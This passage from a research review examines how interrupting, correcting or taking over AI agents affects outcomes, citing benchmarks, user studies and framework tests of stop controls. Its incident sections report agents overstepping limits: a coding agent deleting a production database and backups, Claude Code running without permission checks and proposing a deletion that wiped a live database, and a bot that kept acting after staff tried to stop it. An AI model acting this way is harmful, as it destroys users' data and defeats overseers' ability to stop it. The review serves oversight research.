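A pilot of 50 tasks is still useful for avoiding large losses. MiniMax-M2.1's loss on HotPotQA would amount to about 13 tasks in 50, which would be easy to see. But a pilot this small can't distinguish a two-point gain from a two-point loss. Vasudev and colleagues also caution that estimates from one kind of task may not apply to another.

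They also advise against intervening in the first two steps. Their results on HotPotQA support this, as a rule that allowed rollbacks only after step 5 gave 53%, roughly as good as the critic at its best threshold. But on ALFWorld, late rollbacks reduced Qwen-3-8B's success rate to 4.3%, below the 5.8% it achieved alone and the 7.9% with unrestricted rollbacks. A pilot should therefore test the timing of an intervention as well as its content.

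### Messages from a user who changes the request

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied a more ordinary kind of interruption. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, adapts 165 web tasks with known answers, set on copies of sites such as a forum, an online shop and a map service. A language model rewrote each request to be incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and wrote a message to fix it. Each message is an addition, which supplies a missing requirement, a revision, which corrects a mistake, or a retraction, which withdraws a requirement.

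In one example, a user asks an agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then adds that the trip starts from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent succeeds if it changes the starting point on the map and recalculates both routes. If it acknowledges the message but leaves the old starting point in the form, it reports the wrong difference in travel times.

Zou and colleagues first let the agent work on the flawed request alone. They then replayed that run, inserted the message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. They judged both runs by the corrected request. The table gives the results for added requirements with three of the six models they tested.

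| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoveries | 70 of 143 (r = 49%) | 52 of 151 (r = 34%) | 27 of 151 (r = 18%) |
| Disruptions | 1 of 22 (d = 5%) | 3 of 14 (d = 21%) | 5 of 14 (d = 36%) |
| Break-even failure rate | 8% | 38% | 67% |
| Success without the message | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| Success with the message | 55% | 38% | 22% |

The gains are large, about 42 points for Opus and 30 for Haiku. The disruption rates are much less certain than the recovery rates, because few runs succeeded without the message. With 1 disruption in 22 runs, Opus's true disruption rate could be as high as about 22%.

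These few successes are also unusual. Zou and colleagues designed every message to be necessary, so an agent that didn't receive it should have failed. When one succeeded anyway, presumably either the missing detail didn't matter or the agent guessed it. InterruptBench therefore shares some of the weakness of the driving simulators, where failure without the override is certain.

Retractions measure disruption better, because an agent can often satisfy the real request while obeying an extra restriction. Opus succeeded in 50 runs without the message, and 6 of those (12%) failed with it. Mistral Large 3 succeeded in 21 runs without the message, and 10 of those (48%) failed with it. Even a correct instruction from the user can evidently make an otherwise successful run fail if the agent handles it badly.

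### Whether information explains the difference

The two experiments differ most obviously in the information in the interruptions. InterruptBench's messages contained a correct fact that the agent needed and often could not have discovered. The critic warned only that something might be wrong, based on the same record the agent already had. An agent that is on the right track can't do anything useful with such a warning.

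But the agents also differed. InterruptBench included Claude models that are stronger than Qwen-3-8B, and in its results both r and d depend heavily on the model. With messages of the same quality, Mistral Large 3's break-even rate for additions was eight times that of Opus, so information can't be the whole explanation.

The tasks also differed. The comparison with HotPotQA is unfair because agents there usually succeeded, so interruptions could spoil more runs. ALFWorld is a closer match, and it shows that a high failure rate alone does not make an interruption effective. Qwen-3-8B failed at least 89% of the time there, and Opus and Haiku failed 87% and 92% of the time without the added requirement. At these similar failure rates, the critic's interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs in the pilot, while the user's messages rescued 49% with Opus and 34% with Haiku.

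Timing explains less, although the critic caused harm in the first two steps and InterruptBench's messages arrived after the agent had done more than half of its work. When Zou and colleagues moved the message to 20% of the way through the task, Opus succeeded in 47% of tasks, compared with 14% without the message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached 47%, slightly better than with later messages. Zou and colleagues report that smaller models do worse the later a message arrives, but three of the four sets of results for Haiku are identical to those for DeepSeek-V3.1, so at least some of these results were probably copied by mistake.

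A cleaner test would hold the agent, the task and the moment fixed and change only the message. In *RIPPLE*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with a coding agent built on Qwen3.5-27B. They saved the state of a task after the agent had gone wrong, then restarted the agent from that state several times with different critiques. They counted a run as a recovery if, within eight turns, the agent repaired more tests than it broke.

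| Critique | Recovery | Newly failing tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 6.8% |
| Generic, same length and style | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Evidence of the error only | 44.7% | 5.7% |
| Direction for the repair only | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Full and specific | 62.9% | 2.4% |
| Full and specific, five turns late | 46.0% | 8.5% |
| Specific but wrong | 25.6% | 18.9% |

The generic critique, which resembles Vasudev and colleagues' warning, had almost no effect. A specific and correct critique added 23 points, mostly by telling the agent what to do next. A fluent but wrong critique was considerably worse than no critique. Wrong guidance is probably the greatest danger in a human override too, because a supervisor who has misread the situation may give instructions as specific and confident as those of one who has understood it.

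This is strong evidence for the role of information. However, Xu and colleagues had trained the agent to act on critiques, so good and bad critiques alike might affect an ordinary agent less. They also chose moments when something had gone wrong, so the experiment does not measure how often interruptions disrupt an agent.

A separate comparison in *RIPPLE* suggests that needless reflection may do little harm to a stronger agent. Prompting the untrained model to reflect at regular intervals turned failure into success on 6.6% of the tasks in a software benchmark, and success into failure on 4.8%. When the model was given a larger budget and not interrupted, the figures were 4.4% and 3.5%. Most of the apparent damage from periodic reflection could therefore be variation between runs.

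*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports results consistent with the main test, using a different critic. The critic checked an agent that had received deliberately ambiguous instructions and was about to act on details it had made up. Generic interventions blocked many bad actions but did not tell the agent which detail to correct. Specific feedback cut the share of false blocks by more than two-thirds, to 2.9%.

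Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model. Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57% it reached when undisturbed, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The same model wrote the explanation and did the task, so the added text provided no independent information about which answers were right.

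### A result that information does not explain

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, came close to replicating the ALFWorld experiment with a larger agent, Qwen3-14B. They paused each task, then continued it from the same state both with and without an intervention. Their main intervention was a refresh, which made the agent look around again and showed it the result. In some runs, they had first given the agent an outdated observation, so it was acting on false information.

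This agent completed 93 of 106 tasks when nobody disturbed it, so an agent can do well on ALFWorld. When its observations were correct, an immediate refresh turned 2 of the 13 failures into successes (r = 15%) and 6 of the 93 successes into failures (d = 6%). At those rates, the refresh would fix as many runs as it broke only if the agent failed about 30% of the time, and it actually failed 12% of the time. When the observation was outdated, the refresh fixed 17 runs and broke 10.

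So far, these results fit the information account, since a fresh observation is most useful to an agent that is wrong about its situation. Asking the agent to rethink its plan without a new observation also had the expected effect. The request lowered performance by 14.9 points when nothing was wrong, and raised it by only 1.5 points when the agent had been acting on outdated information for four steps.

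But Xiao and colleagues also tested a refresh whose result they hid from the agent. In the outdated runs, this hidden refresh gained 10.5 points, compared with 13.4 for the full refresh, and produced eight of the same ten rescues. An interruption can therefore sometimes help without giving the agent new information. The extra action may have broken up a repetitive pattern, or the agent may have gathered the missing information itself in later steps.

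The effect needs confirmation, because in a second set of 100 tasks the full refresh gained only 4 points when the agent's observations were outdated and made no difference on average when they were correct. Xiao and colleagues made the agent choose its most likely output every time, which removes random variation between identical runs. Even so, any inserted text or action can change what an agent does next, and some of those changes will lead to success by luck.

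Interrupting an agent seems worthwhile mainly when the interruption gives it specific, correct information. The agent's ability to use that information matters almost as much. Merely asking an agent to reconsider is usually a bad idea when it is doing well.

### Whether to intervene at once or wait

A mistake that a supervisor spots does not necessarily mean the run is failing. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop software. The agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without help. Half of the corrections in desktop tasks took at most two steps, and half of those in web tasks took at most three, though the slowest correction took 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66% of its errors in the desktop tasks, compared with 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

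This favours waiting a few steps, especially with a capable agent and a reversible mistake. Xu and colleagues' results favour acting quickly, since a five-turn delay erased 16.9 of the 23.1 points that a good critique had gained. The two findings are compatible because the coding agent had gone wrong and the critique contained the fix. A supervisor who knows the right correction should probably give it at once, while one who only has doubts will often learn more by watching another two or three steps. Neither study covers errors that do immediate damage, where waiting may do too much harm.

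Ideally, a supervisor would predict the effect of intervening rather than whether the run will fail. Xiao and colleagues built a program that estimates the chance of success with and without a refresh. Across 300 test runs, it rescued 11 and disrupted 2, and it did not intervene in any of the 75 runs with correct observations. A simpler program that looked only for signs of a faulty observation, and intervened about as often, rescued 6 runs and disrupted none. The difference could easily be due to chance, but both programs were much better than Vasudev and colleagues' critic at leaving good runs undisturbed.

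Meta has tried targeted guidance on a much larger scale. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches the company's coding agents for loops, faulty tool calls and departures from the user's instructions, then tells the agent how to correct them. After a single intervention, 90.9% of 5,194 flagged runs recovered, according to a judging model. Many of these agents would have corrected themselves anyway, so this figure can't be used as the recovery rate r. It also covers only flagged runs, so it can't be used to calculate a disruption rate. A 15-day randomised trial provides more convincing evidence. Sessions with the system had fewer failed tool calls and needed fewer interventions by engineers, so the guidance seems to have helped on the whole.

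### When the interruption comes from a person

Neither of the two main experiments measured what happens when a person takes control. In Vasudev and colleagues' study, a model decided when to interrupt, and the agent always continued the task afterwards. InterruptBench's messages imitate a user's, but a language model wrote them and a fixed rule determined when they arrived, whereas real users may be late, vague or mistaken. The messages do resemble the most common kind of human help, since people in *Atria Dawn* (2026) mostly supplied context or a diagnosis and rarely took over the work. The models tested are also behind the best ones of late 2026, so the measured rates will probably become outdated before the methods do.

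*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 participants using an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as making a payment or choosing an itinerary, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct or replace the agent's actions, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Those who could control the actions specified one themselves 445 times in 744 tasks.

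| | No control | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Task 1, flawed plan | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Task 4, good plan | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Task 6, good plan but frequent wrong choice | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The average success rates combine runs that human intervention rescued with runs it ruined, and the two effects largely cancel out. In task 4, the agent's plan was already correct, and participants who edited it made it worse on average. Letting people edit the plan lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%, so their changes must have ruined at least a fifth of the runs that would have succeeded. Different people took part in each condition, so it is impossible to identify which runs these were.

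In task 6 the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting participants control the actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, while letting them control the plan did not help. In task 1 the plan combined two actions in one step, and the agent skipped one of the payments. Only participants who could edit the plan fixed this. A person therefore needs access to the part of the process that contains the mistake. A single recovery rate for "human oversight" would not show this.

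Participants also missed mistakes they could have corrected. In task 6, the description gave them enough information to notice that the itinerary was wrong, but more than three-quarters of the runs failed even when participants could replace the agent's choice. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans led people to trust the agent when it was wrong.

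## How people take over web, office and coding agents

In He and colleagues' experiment, the researchers decided which controls each participant had. But people who use agents for their own work can choose whether to correct the agent, take over for a few steps or finish the task by hand. They mostly choose the smaller interventions and rarely take over fully, so it is hard to find out how often a takeover ruins a task.

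### When web users step in

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 tasks with CowPilot, an open-source web agent. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and chose the other ten themselves. They could pause the agent at any step, act on the page themselves and let it resume. The dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 recordings that show whether the person or the agent took each step.

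On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6. On tasks the participants chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. These averages imply about 500 human steps in total, but Guo and colleagues also report 1,476, so it is uncertain how much of the work people did.

Participants often intervened because the agent had clicked on the wrong thing or was repeating a useless action. They also helped it with dropdown menus, captchas and other parts of a page that it could not handle. In other cases the agent had followed its instructions, but the user had left out a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and noticed the omission only when the agent went against it. These last interventions resemble the messages in InterruptBench because they supply information the agent could not have known.

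Some participants took control before anything had gone wrong, especially to prevent a mistake they could not undo. They did this mostly in tasks they had already repeated because of earlier errors. Like the test driver in Mountain View, they acted as a precaution, and some may have interrupted a run that would have succeeded. CowCorpus has no matching runs without the intervention, so it can't be used to check this.

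Guo and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to sort the 20 users into four groups. They based the groups on how often each user intervened, how many steps the user took relative to the agent, how far into the task those steps came, and how often the agent acted again afterwards.

| Group | Interventions | Timing | Handback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rare or none | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selective and short | Earlier | Usual |
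| Hands-on | Frequent | Fairly late | Some of the time |
| Takeover | Infrequent | Late | Seldom |

People in the takeover group tended to finish the task themselves once they had stepped in, partly because they tended to step in late. A handback counts only if the agent takes at least one more step, so someone who steps in to make the final click is counted as keeping control. The low number of handbacks therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people had lost confidence in the agent.

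The four groups plausibly describe how people work, but 20 people is a small sample to divide four ways, and an algorithm set to find four groups will always return four. Data on the takeover group are especially sparse. When Guo and colleagues trained a model on that group, they had only 11 steps at which a user had intervened.

### Predicting when a person will intervene

If an agent could predict when its user was about to step in, it could pause then and otherwise avoid interrupting the user. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. The best, a version of the open-weight model Gemma 27B, was correct on 85.3% of the test steps, 61 percentage points more than before training.

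The model trained to predict user interventions was right 85.3% of the time, no better than a program that always predicts no intervention, because users intervened at only about one step in seven. The published scores imply that the model caught 8 of the 37 interventions in the test and raised 8 false alarms. Half of its alarms were therefore correct, compared with about 15% for alarms raised at random, but it missed more than three-quarters of the interventions.

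Guo and colleagues then built the predictions into a web agent that asks for help only when an intervention seems likely. Sixteen people tried it and answered six questions about things like effort, control and speed. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than the original agent's. Twelve of the 16 had never used the original, and the other four had more practice by then, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the predictions. The study also didn't measure task completion.

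Even a perfect prediction of when users will intervene would not show whether intervening is a good idea. The models learn from what users did, including any needless interventions, so an agent that follows their predictions will invite more needless interventions.

### How often people take over completely

The clearest figures on full takeovers come from *Atria Dawn*, which describes how the developers of a language model used AI agents to build it. For 588 tasks, the developers recorded a difficulty and how work resumed. The agent recovered by itself in 23.0% of these tasks, and people helped in 76.0%. People most often added context or clarified what they wanted (35.2%), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). They edited part of the work in 3.2% of the tasks and took over in 0.7%, or about four tasks.

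These figures come from 56 participants who were developing an AI model, so they were probably much better than most people at telling an agent what to do. An accountant might well find it easier to finish a spreadsheet than to explain what is wrong with it. Participants also answered from memory, and only about the most consequential difficulty in each task. The 0.7% figure understates how much of the work they did by hand, since they directly edited 19.2% of the 354 outputs that needed substantial revision.

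OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the company's own research staff. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. The figure counts one-line instructions and takeovers together. It also covers only successes, so we can't tell whether runs with an intervention did better than runs without one.

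Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a much larger group, the users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People who had used it for about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.) Experienced users also let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. They seem to watch the agent and step in rather than routinely approve its actions.

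Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In only 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or deploying the code. If that share is the same for new and experienced users, users interrupt for this reason in about 0.4% to 0.6% of turns. In another 7% of interruptions, the user had received enough help to continue alone, which is a harmless kind of takeover.

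The three sources count different things (tasks that ran into difficulty, successful tasks and turns), so their percentages can't be averaged. But both sources that give reasons for interventions suggest that people intervene mainly to steer the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, describes a similar division of labour, in which people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

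The need for intervention may also be falling. Anthropic found that among its own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Both changes would be expected if the agent improved, and they do not show that intervening less caused the success.

### Failures that nobody could stop

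These figures all come from people who were able to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* sorts its 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In one kind, which includes 60 incidents, somebody could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it. The agent was highly autonomous in 54 of those. In one, a coding agent in the editor Cursor deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. That is close to the time drivers get to take over, but no takeover request preceded the deletion. Requiring the agent to ask before deleting anything would have been more useful than a faster stop button.

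In the 42 cases mentioned earlier, people tried to regain control and failed. For instance, staff at an Australian telecommunications firm tried to stop a bot that was dispatching technicians by mistake, but it kept dispatching them.

The 60 cases are 8.6% of the collection, and the 42 failed attempts are 6%. These are shares of reported failures, not rates of harm, which would require knowing how often people overrode an agent. The two groups can't be added together because one incident can belong to several categories. The collection is also incomplete. The researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 qualified, which suggests they missed about 230 in all.

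None of the 12 categories covers harm done by a successful takeover. The closest one covers only failed attempts to restore human control. If an engineer regains control of a server and then deletes the wrong database, the incident fits none of the categories. The researchers would probably have left it out of the collection anyway, because they excluded cases in which the agent had not caused the failure or harm. The absence of such cases therefore doesn't show that they are rare.

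### What a successor has to reconstruct

A person who takes over in time still has to work out what the agent tried and assumed, and may not know whether an unfamiliar file is part of the solution or left over from a test.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work it takes to recover this information. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems in real software projects. Each task should take a programmer between 15 minutes and four hours. A Qwen model began each task, and the researchers saved its work up to three times, after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This gave them 181 unfinished jobs to hand over.

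A second model then continued each job four times from identical files. Each time, it received the original task and either no information about its predecessor's work, the complete log, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields such as changed files, test results and remaining uncertainty. The table gives the share of jobs the second model solved under each condition and the median number of events it needed, counting both its actions and its tools' outputs.

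| Information besides the files | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Complete log | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Structured note | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Information about the earlier work saves effort. The complete log cut the number of events by more than half for every successor, and the notes cut it by 20% to 46%. The effect on success was smaller. Summaries and structured notes produced a statistically significant gain only for Devstral, the weakest of the three successors when given only the files.

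Information beyond the files helped most after a failed test, which is presumably when a supervisor is most likely to step in. With only the files, Qwen needed a median of 122 events after the failed test and Devstral needed 191. Adding information raised the share of solved jobs by up to 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral.

The experiment also shows that some takeovers ruined good work. In 61 of the 181 jobs, the saved files already passed the official tests, so a successor that changed nothing would have succeeded. Devstral, given only the files, solved 62 jobs, at least 15 of which had been unfinished. It therefore kept at most 47 of the 61 finished jobs intact and broke at least 14 (23%). With the complete log, it broke at most 13, and probably far fewer. Unlike most figures on takeovers, these measure disruption directly, because the outcome without any further changes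 is known.

But all of the successors were models, and people might do better or worse. A programmer may already know the project, which should make it easier to see what the agent was trying to do. But people read more slowly than models. The prompt containing the complete log had a median length of 87,000 characters, which would take a person roughly an hour to read. The structured note added only about 2,800 characters to the task alone, or a few minutes' reading. The short note therefore seems the better starting point for people, with the log available for checking.

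When a person hands back control, the agent can undo a good override if it does not recognise what the person did. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 10 professional designers share a canvas in the design program Figma with an agent. The agent sometimes misread or reversed their edits, which discouraged them from intervening. The researchers then built an agent that tracked the user's changes and adjusted its plan to them. Twelve designers used it for two days and worked at the same time as the agent in about a third of 255 turns, for example by taking over pending parts of the job or developing copies of its unfinished designs.

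### Finding the mistake

Reading an agent's record is also hard. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 employees of a large technology firm using Magentic-UI, a web agent that shows its steps and lets the user take over the browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of those ten, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

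The researchers later designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Another 12 people used both the new and original displays to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. The new display cut the average time to identify a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds, but accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%.

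Participants worked faster with the new display, but the reported averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose slightly because they wrongly rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the original.

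If these participants had been supervising the agent, their recovery rate could not have exceeded 54%, because they could not have corrected mistakes they did not notice. They would rarely have ruined good work, since they almost never rejected a correct answer. They might catch even fewer mistakes in ordinary use, because in the study half of the answers were wrong and participants knew that their job was to check them.

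In an earlier test of three ways to summarise the record, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, which may be one reason for the misses. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks were different and there were only 12 participants. A handoff note should therefore probably focus on what the agent assumed and what it failed to find, since a tidy account of its steps may mainly reassure the reader.

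### Where takeovers improved results

An expert who watches the agent from the start avoids much of this reconstruction. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in professional software, tested this in the code editor VSCode. A human expert watched the agent work, took control when it made a serious error or was about to do something irreversible, fixed the problem and handed control back.

| Agent and tasks | Success alone | Success with takeovers | Takeovers per task | Time in control per task |
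|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic | 55.6% | 100% | 1.0 | 16.0 s |
| GPT-5, harder | 26.7% | 73.3% | 2.9 | 47.5 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic | 38.9% | 100% | 1.4 | 20.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, harder | 6.7% | 66.7% | 3.9 | 62.4 s |

These gains are larger than those from messages in InterruptBench. The takeovers also saved steps. On the harder tasks, Qwen2.5-VL needed an average of 12.5 steps with an expert's help and 44.6 without. The gains depended on somebody watching the agents. When the agents had to ask for help themselves, they rarely did, and GPT-5's success rate on the harder tasks rose only to 33.3%.

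The results also limit how much harm the experts can have done. The percentages fit 18 basic tasks and 15 harder ones. Every basic task succeeded with takeovers, so the experts ruined none of the 17 basic runs that the two agents would have completed alone. On the harder tasks, GPT-5's successes rose from 4 to 11, which could mean anything from seven recoveries and no disruptions to eleven recoveries and four disruptions. The recovery rate was therefore at least 64%, but the disruption rate can't be calculated from these totals.

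It is less clear whether the experts' time was well spent. The times in the table include only the periods when the expert was in control, not the time spent watching. Experts who did the benchmark's basic tasks by hand took an average of 14.8 seconds, slightly less than they spent in control when helping either agent. The harder tasks took an average of 83.1 seconds by hand. These averages include 12 programs besides VSCode, so the comparison is rough. Still, a takeover can rescue the agent's run and take the person longer than doing the task alone.

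None of these studies counts the tasks that a human takeover ruined, and no such count appears to exist for software agents. The nearest evidence is indirect. Participants in He and colleagues' study ruined some runs, but they did so by editing a good plan, not by taking over. Devstral took over and broke finished work, but it is a model, not a person. In *ProSoftArena*, human experts took over and did no such damage on basic tasks, but they knew the software well and had watched the whole run.

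Ordinary use is unlikely to provide the missing evidence, because full takeovers are rare. If people take over in 0.7% of tasks that run into difficulty and ruin a tenth of the tasks they take over, a researcher would have to examine about 1,400 difficult tasks to find one ruined by a takeover. Even then, the researcher could not tell from the record how the agent would have finished the task.

An experiment could answer the question much faster by applying Canale and Soulis's method to people. Whenever a person took control, the agent would also continue from a saved copy of the same state. The virtual machines in *ProSoftArena* can already return to a saved state before each task. Some participants should watch from the start and others should join halfway through, and some of the runs they join must be going well.

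## What stopping an agent does to unfinished work

Ruined tasks are hard to count for software agents, but regulators have documented a costly intervention in an older kind of automation. On 1 August 2012, staff at the brokerage Knight Capital tried to repair a trading system while it was still trading. They made the problem worse by removing new code from servers where it was working correctly. The system was conventional software, not AI, but interrupting any program that acts on the outside world can make a problem worse in a similar way.

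### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's router split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to Power Peg, a function that Knight no longer used but had never deleted.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg |
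| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and does not retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code on its router's servers but misses one of the eight |
| 1 August, 8:01 | The first of 97 automatic emails names the error, but nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server starts sending orders without limit |
| Next 45 minutes | Staff search for the cause and remove the new code from the other seven servers |
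| About 10:15 | Knight stops sending the orders |

The new code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag started the new function on the seven updated servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and kept trading. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 90,000 a minute.

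When staff removed the new code, incoming orders still carried the flag, so the seven servers began running Power Peg too. Staff presumably thought it was safe to return to the version that had worked the week before, when orders didn't carry the flag. The SEC doesn't say when staff removed the code or estimate how much the removal added to the loss, so we can't say how much of the harm came from the override.

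Disconnecting the router would have been better, though it would have interrupted trading for legitimate customers, since the router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight had also given its technical staff no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. But Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of trading, and the interruption would probably have cost far less.

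Disconnecting the system early would not have reversed the trades already made. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Its losses came from those positions.

### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping an agent does not freeze its unfinished work, because part of that work is in systems that belong to other people.

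Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a hotel stay from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent plans to cancel the Tuesday room and then book one for Thursday. The traveller sees something odd on the screen and presses stop just after the cancellation. The traveller now has no room, which is worse than if the agent had finished or never started.

The cancellation is a completed side effect, but it only makes sense together with the booking. If the traveller presses stop a second later, the booking request may be in flight, meaning the agent has sent it but the hotel has not replied. The traveller then can't tell whether a room is booked. The agent has not sent the email yet, so the stop prevents it.

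*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calls the moment an action leaves the system its commit point. Blocking the action is enough before that point, but afterwards somebody has to repair its effects, which may be impossible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, notes that such effects often cannot literally be undone because the agent does not own them.

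The repair can also do more damage than the interrupted work. Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, described a case in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and Fortune (2026) also reported it. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a file of the ones it manages. That file was on his old laptop, so Terraform had no record of any resources on the new one and planned to create about a hundred, when he expected five or six. The agent was running without permission checks and had already begun when he stopped it.

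Stopping the agent was reasonable, but it left unwanted resources behind. Grigorev told the agent to delete only those and to leave the live site alone. Meanwhile he copied over the original record, and the agent unpacked it into its working folder. The agent then suggested deleting everything listed in the record with one command. He agreed, not realising that the record now included the live site. The command deleted his production database and its attached backups. Amazon, his cloud provider, had kept a hidden copy and took 24 hours to make it available.

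At Knight and on Grigorev's platform, people were repairing a live system whose software and records no longer matched. Stopping an agent should therefore produce a list of what it has completed, what is still in progress and which pairs are incomplete. Whoever takes over needs that list before changing anything.

### When the stop control reports too much

Such a list is useful only if the work has really stopped. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested this for six frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. An operator would expect nothing to happen while a run is paused for approval, each action to happen only once after the run resumes, and nothing further to happen after the software reports a cancellation or timeout. None of the six frameworks met all the expectations that applied to it.

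The tests used small programs with no language model, so the result depended only on the framework. Each simulated action wrote a line to a log when it would have taken effect, and Khan compared the time of that entry with the time of the stop.

| Framework | Another action takes effect during an approval pause | Action runs twice after resuming | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
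|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such pause | Not tested | Yes | Lands before the late timeout report |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

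LangGraph and its JavaScript version run actions twice because both restart an interrupted step from the beginning. If one step of the hotel task books the Thursday room and then pauses for approval to email the client, approving the email can book a second room. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. The three frameworks that passed this test save completed work and do not repeat it.

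Late actions mostly come from worker threads, which run a slow tool alongside the main program. Cancelling the run stops the main program from waiting for the thread but does not stop the thread. The traveller may therefore read that the run is cancelled while the booking is still going through. CrewAI reports a timeout only after the overdue action has finished, so the operator waits past the deadline and the action happens anyway.

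At least two of these failures are avoidable, since some frameworks did not repeat actions after resuming or let them take effect after a timeout. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, will not set its own time limit on a tool that it could not interrupt. But all five frameworks with an approval pause let another action through during the pause, and all six frameworks let an action take effect after a cancellation. Khan also tested Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows that records each completed task. Temporal did not repeat a completed action even when Khan forced it to replay its whole history. But a cancelled task could still take effect unless it regularly reported back to Temporal, which delivers cancellations only through those reports.

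The tests show that the failures can happen, but not how often. Khan searched public issue trackers for evidence from ordinary use and found 13 incidents that others had reported in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six involved work that ran again after a resume, five involved pauses for several approvals at once, and two involved work that continued after a cancellation. None of the five reports about approvals describes an action that took effect while somebody was deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes only from tests.

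The count of thirteen is a minimum, because operators who never learn that a cancelled action went through won't report it. Most of the reports come from the project with the largest tracker.

### Checkpoints and actions that are safe to repeat

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state that a user can return to. Claude Code saves one before each of the user's prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can restore the files, the conversation or both.

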